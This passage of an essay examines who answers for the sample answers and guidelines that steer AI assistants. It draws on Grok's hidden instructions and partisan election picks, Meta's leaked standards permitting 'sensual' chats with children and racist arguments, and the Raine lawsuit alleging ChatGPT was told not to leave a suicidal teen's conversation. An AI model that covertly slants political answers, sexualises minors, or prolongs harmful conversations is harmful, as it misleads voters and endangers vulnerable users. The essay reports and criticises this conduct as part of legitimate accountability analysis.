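Limits on access do little against an order from the top, as does a second approver who works for the same boss. A signature only confirms that the boss's version is the official one. Records and tests outside the organisation's control are more useful. The New York Times could link Grok's answers to particular dates because it had the old prompts. It could also compare them with the much more neutral answers from a version that xAI sold to businesses without those instructions. The council could likewise let anyone put a question to its assistant with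 and without the council's examples. If the assistant is fine-tuned, people could compare it with the model the council started from.

Outside tests can show that a model leans one way, but often not why. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and an OpenAI model picked the Democrat in 97%. These figures alone don't show that anyone at either company ordered the result. The researchers didn't allow the models to hedge, and OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

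Web searches may explain much of Grok's lean. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users couldn't see. Auditors who could inspect everything that steers the model, including its example sets, would have a better chance of separating these causes.

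The council could make a concealed order harder by committing in advance to publish every change to a contested example a week before it takes effect. This would also give residents' organisations time to use any veto they have. The outside record-keeper could compare the hash of the live set with the published one every day and announce any mismatch. A leader who wanted to slant the Harbour Street answers could still ask councillors to abolish these rules, but would have to do so at a public meeting.

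## Who answers for a contested example?

Organisations tend to answer for their examples only when a journalist, a legislator or a court makes them. Answering for an example means explaining why it is in the set and correcting it if it is wrong. Legal liability is narrower, because many bad model answers offend or mislead people without causing an injury that a court would compensate.

### Meta's sample answers

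In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Many entries gave sample answers marked acceptable or unacceptable, so the document worked much like an example set. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

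The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and the acceptable samples included compliments on an eight-year-old's body. A chatbot could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people or, with a disclaimer, a false story about a living royal's health. It could produce pictures of elderly people being punched. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

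Hardly anyone would defend the entries about children. Some of the others are closer to contested examples, because a satirist might defend the false story and a film-maker might defend the violent picture.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated document.

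In a statement quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, Meta said its policies prohibited content that sexualises children. It described the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" as separate from those policies. But a contractor deciding whether an answer is acceptable will probably follow the most similar example, whatever the policy says. If a company takes responsibility for its policies but not its examples, nobody answers for the guidance that contractors use.

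Three departments signed off on Meta's document of more than 200 pages, but that doesn't establish who chose any particular sample or whether the approvers read it. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found the secrecy frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how a system should behave.

### Legislators, attorneys general and courts

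Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the day after the story appeared. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft of the standards and the "decision trail" behind any revision, meaning who decided, when and why. He also asked what Meta had changed across its products. That question matters because deleting a passage from a document doesn't change a model already trained on it. In September, Hawley also sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

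Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It later paused teenagers' access to the characters while it rebuilt the feature, though teenagers could still use its main assistant (Digital Watch, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*).

The court case that has advanced furthest began before the leak, in December 2023, when New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over child safety on its social networks. The chatbots later became part of the case. According to a 2024 meeting summary in court filings described in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". In other messages, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Stone replied that the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit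 chatbots not be available to younger users.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. On 6 August the judge also found that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

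Chatbots take up three of the 201 numbered paragraphs in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), apart from a short summary of expert testimony. The judge remarked on Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, and held that Meta should have expected misuse. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. In the three chatbot paragraphs, he made no finding about who approved the sample answers. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would appeal.

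Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about its social networks, without admitting wrongdoing. None of the terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) is a rule about chatbots. The settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to internal documents, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

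### Behaviour guidelines as evidence

Meta's standards became public through a leak. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and a family suing the company has made the document's history part of their case.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In an amended complaint filed in October, they allege that OpenAI weakened its protocols two months before Adam's death by removing suicide and self-harm from a list in the Model Spec, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case* reports that they also allege OpenAI instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation".

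Dated guidelines can help a claimant show that a company chose a model's behaviour. Comparing versions may also show what the company knew about a risk when it made a change. The family's lawyers told TIME (2025) that the amendment turns a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. They will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They will probably also have to connect the guidelines to what the model did, since a model may not behave as OpenAI intended.

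OpenAI responds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats and that these need more context. It has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The Raines have asked for a jury trial, and their claims about the Model Spec remain allegations.

Many similar cases have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that California's courts have grouped many of the private suits there into one coordinated proceeding. On 13 and 14 October 2026, claimants filed 13 more complaints around the country, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Florida sued in June on similar grounds. These are allegations too, so it is still unclear how much weight a jury will give a company's own behaviour guidelines.

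The defendants in Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* include OpenAI's companies, its chief executive Sam Altman, and "John Doe Employees 1-10", a placeholder for people whose names the claimants don't yet know. An outsider who objects to a guideline usually can't tell who wrote it, who approved it, or whether the writer had any choice.

These lawsuits could discourage companies from writing detailed guidelines. Critics can compare versions of the Model Spec because OpenAI publishes them, and they would have less to examine if a company wrote nothing down. If courts only used written guidelines against the companies that wrote them, lawyers would advise keeping them short and vague. A rule that also penalised missing records would reduce that temptation.

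### Two ways to lose responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control the machine and predict what it will do. When a machine learns its behaviour, perhaps nobody can do either, so it seems unfair to blame anyone. Example sets widen the gap by dividing the work. Suppose an officer writes fifty fair answers about streets, a supplier trains the model on them, and the assistant starts giving callous answers about school mergers. No one person controlled that outcome, and research on narrow training suggests that even specialists might not have predicted it.

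But the council knew, or should have known, that training can have surprising effects. It could have tested the assistant on other subjects, started with a small trial and kept a way to switch it off. The officer may not be to blame for the callous answers, but the council must still answer for releasing the assistant untested. There is a real gap in who can be blamed, but a much smaller one in who must check, explain and repair.

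Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a different problem, agency laundering, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone who is responsible for a decision hands part of it to a technology or process and presents it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suited to the job. When things go wrong, the process shields that person from demands for an explanation. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody has control, agency laundering involves someone who has control and hides it. Their cases include Facebook's automated advertising categories and software that scores schoolteachers.

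The process can also be a group of people, as when a council drops dissenting residents from a panel and then says that residents chose the answer. A developer could do the same with experts. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on sensitive conversations, but it wrote the guides that defined a good answer. If it replied to a complaint with "doctors approved it", it would leave out its own role.

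Whether an organisation delegates to evade responsibility depends on what the annotators, experts or residents could change and whether it describes their role honestly. Responsibility differs across Coyne's three roles. If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, the designers must answer for every result. If annotators give evidence, they answer for its honesty, and the designers answer for relying on it. If a panel has real authority, it shares responsibility for the decision.

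That last arrangement has a weakness, because voters can remove a councillor but not a resident who was chosen by lot and whose panel has finished its work. The council therefore still has to answer for the question the panel considered, who sat on it, what information it received and how the assistant applied its decision. The council should be able to give the panel's reasons without pretending to have made the decision itself.

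### One disputed answer, from author to council

Suppose the council rents its assistant from a software firm, which makes the firm the deployer. The firm bought a set of sample answers from a data supplier. In one, a freelance author called the loss of parking "a minor inconvenience for drivers". A wheelchair user asks how she will reach the Harbour Street pharmacy if the parking spaces go, and she complains when the assistant repeats the phrase.

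| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Author | That the phrase takes a side, but not who would read it | The wording, unless the supplier's guide called for reassurance |
| Supplier | What its guide asked for, and whether any disabled people wrote or reviewed answers | The guide, the choice of authors and the checks |
| Developer | That its model tends to copy the framing of examples, but nothing about Harbour Street | The model's general behaviour towards disabled users, and its advice to deployers |
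| Deployer | Which examples the software retrieved, and how the assistant answered test questions | The example store, the tests and the release |
| Public body | That disabled residents rely on those spaces, because they said so in its consultation | The contract, the launch and whether to keep the assistant running |

The council knew about the spaces but couldn't edit the examples, and the firm that could edit them didn't know about the spaces, so each could truthfully tell the resident that it had lacked something it needed. Mushkani describes the same fragmentation in public bodies' use of prompts, where the provider controls the model, the vendor controls the prompt templates, and the public institution gets the outputs without an audit trail.

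The firm can at least test whether the example caused the answer by asking the resident's question 20 times with the example in place and 20 times without it. If the phrase disappears without the example, the supplier's set is the likely cause. If the assistant still plays down the loss of the spaces, the cause is probably the firm's instructions, another example or the developer's training. With a fine-tuned model, the firm would have to retrain without the example to make the same comparison.

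The resident shouldn't have to wait for the result. She dealt with the council, which chose the service and put its name on it, so the council should answer her and then take the matter up with the firm. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

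The council can do more than apologise only if its contract gives it some control. Mushkani suggests that procurement documents could cite a particular version of a prompt collection and include commitments on responding to incidents. The council's contract could do the same for examples, and could require the firm to suspend a disputed one within a day. The freelancer is the least to blame. They chose a careless phrase, but they were paid by the task and following another company's guide, and four organisations had the chance to catch the mistake.

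### What the EU's new liability rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Product liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A maker remains liable for defects that arise later from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original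 maker's control can become liable as if it were the maker. That rule might cover a deployer whose fine-tuning made a safe assistant dangerous, but probably not one that added a few examples about streets.

The rules on evidence could matter most for example sets. A claimant who presents enough to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

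A family in an EU country might therefore obtain the sample answers and annotators' instructions that shaped a chatbot's advice to their child, if the court thought them relevant. A developer that could not produce its records might fare worse in a disclosure dispute than one whose records were embarrassing. This gives companies a reason to keep records, although the directive doesn't require anyone to record every example.

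The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It does not compensate for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. If the Harbour Street dispute took place in an EU country, the wheelchair user could not claim under the directive for the insult, nor could a shopkeeper who thought the assistant biased. A teenager made ill by a health assistant's fasting plan might have a claim.

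Even then, the developer could argue that the answer was only information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the meaning of "product". In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column gave harmful advice about a horseradish poultice. The claimant would reply that a chatbot, unlike a printed column, composes its advice through software that somebody designed and trained. Until courts decide between these arguments, it is uncertain how far the directive covers harmful answers.

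### What answering for an example would take

Liability can compensate an injured person, usually years later, but it does little for someone who objects to an answer today. Four practices would help: a named owner for each example set, published reasons for its contested entries, an appeal with a deadline, and correction of models already trained. Some organisations have adopted parts of these practices.

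| Practice | Closest existing version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Anthropic credits the main authors of Claude's constitution | The people responsible for the example sets made from it |
| Published reasons | OpenAI briefly explains what is wrong with the bad sample answers in its Model Spec | The far larger sets used in training |
| Appeal with a deadline | Prompt Commons provides for a time-limited review, a recorded result and an appeal | Use in a public service |
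| Correction of trained models | OpenAI treats behaviour that contradicts its Model Spec as a bug to fix | Any right for an outsider to demand a fix, or a date for it |

No large developer appears to offer all four to the people who use its models. Meta's response to Reuters fell short on at least the second, since it withdrew some entries but kept the revised text private.

One person, rather than a department, should own the example set and have the power to suspend an example. The council could publish the owner's job title instead of their name, so that an angry resident doesn't turn up at their house. Ownership should stay with that job title when staff change. There would then always be someone to receive complaints, though other people could also write and judge the examples.

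Published reasons should explain the choice well enough for someone to challenge it, which "inconsistent with our policies" doesn't do. For the pharmacy answer, the council might write, "We removed this sample because it treated disabled parking as a convenience for drivers."

Deadlines are practical, since courts and regulators already impose them for other complaints. The New Mexico court ordered Meta to have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. The multistate settlement would require Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Contested examples need more thought than these reports, so the council might have 20 working days to decide an ordinary appeal, but suspend a harmful answer within a day.

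In the New Mexico case, the judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor, partly because the standards the monitor would apply were "extremely vague and, often, aspirational". He set specific requirements instead. A promise that the assistant will be fair would be just as vague and hard to enforce. Anyone can check a narrower promise, such as that the assistant will mention disabled parking whenever it describes the effects of the Harbour Street scheme.

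Appeals would take up staff time, and a language model can write a hundred of them in a minute. The council could group appeals that make the same argument, answer each group once and publish the answer. It should not rank the groups by size, because one wheelchair user may have found a mistake that isn't mentioned in a thousand form letters.

Correcting a fine-tuned model takes longer. The council could add an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap while the firm retrains the model, then test related questions as well as the one in the complaint. One precedent for ordering this kind of repair is from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The order covered the trained models as well as the files, though it concerned how the company got its data,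 not whether its examples were good.

The council would also have to correct the answer the wheelchair user received. It could tell her how she will be able to reach the pharmacy, and post the correction where other residents who got the same answer are likely to see it.
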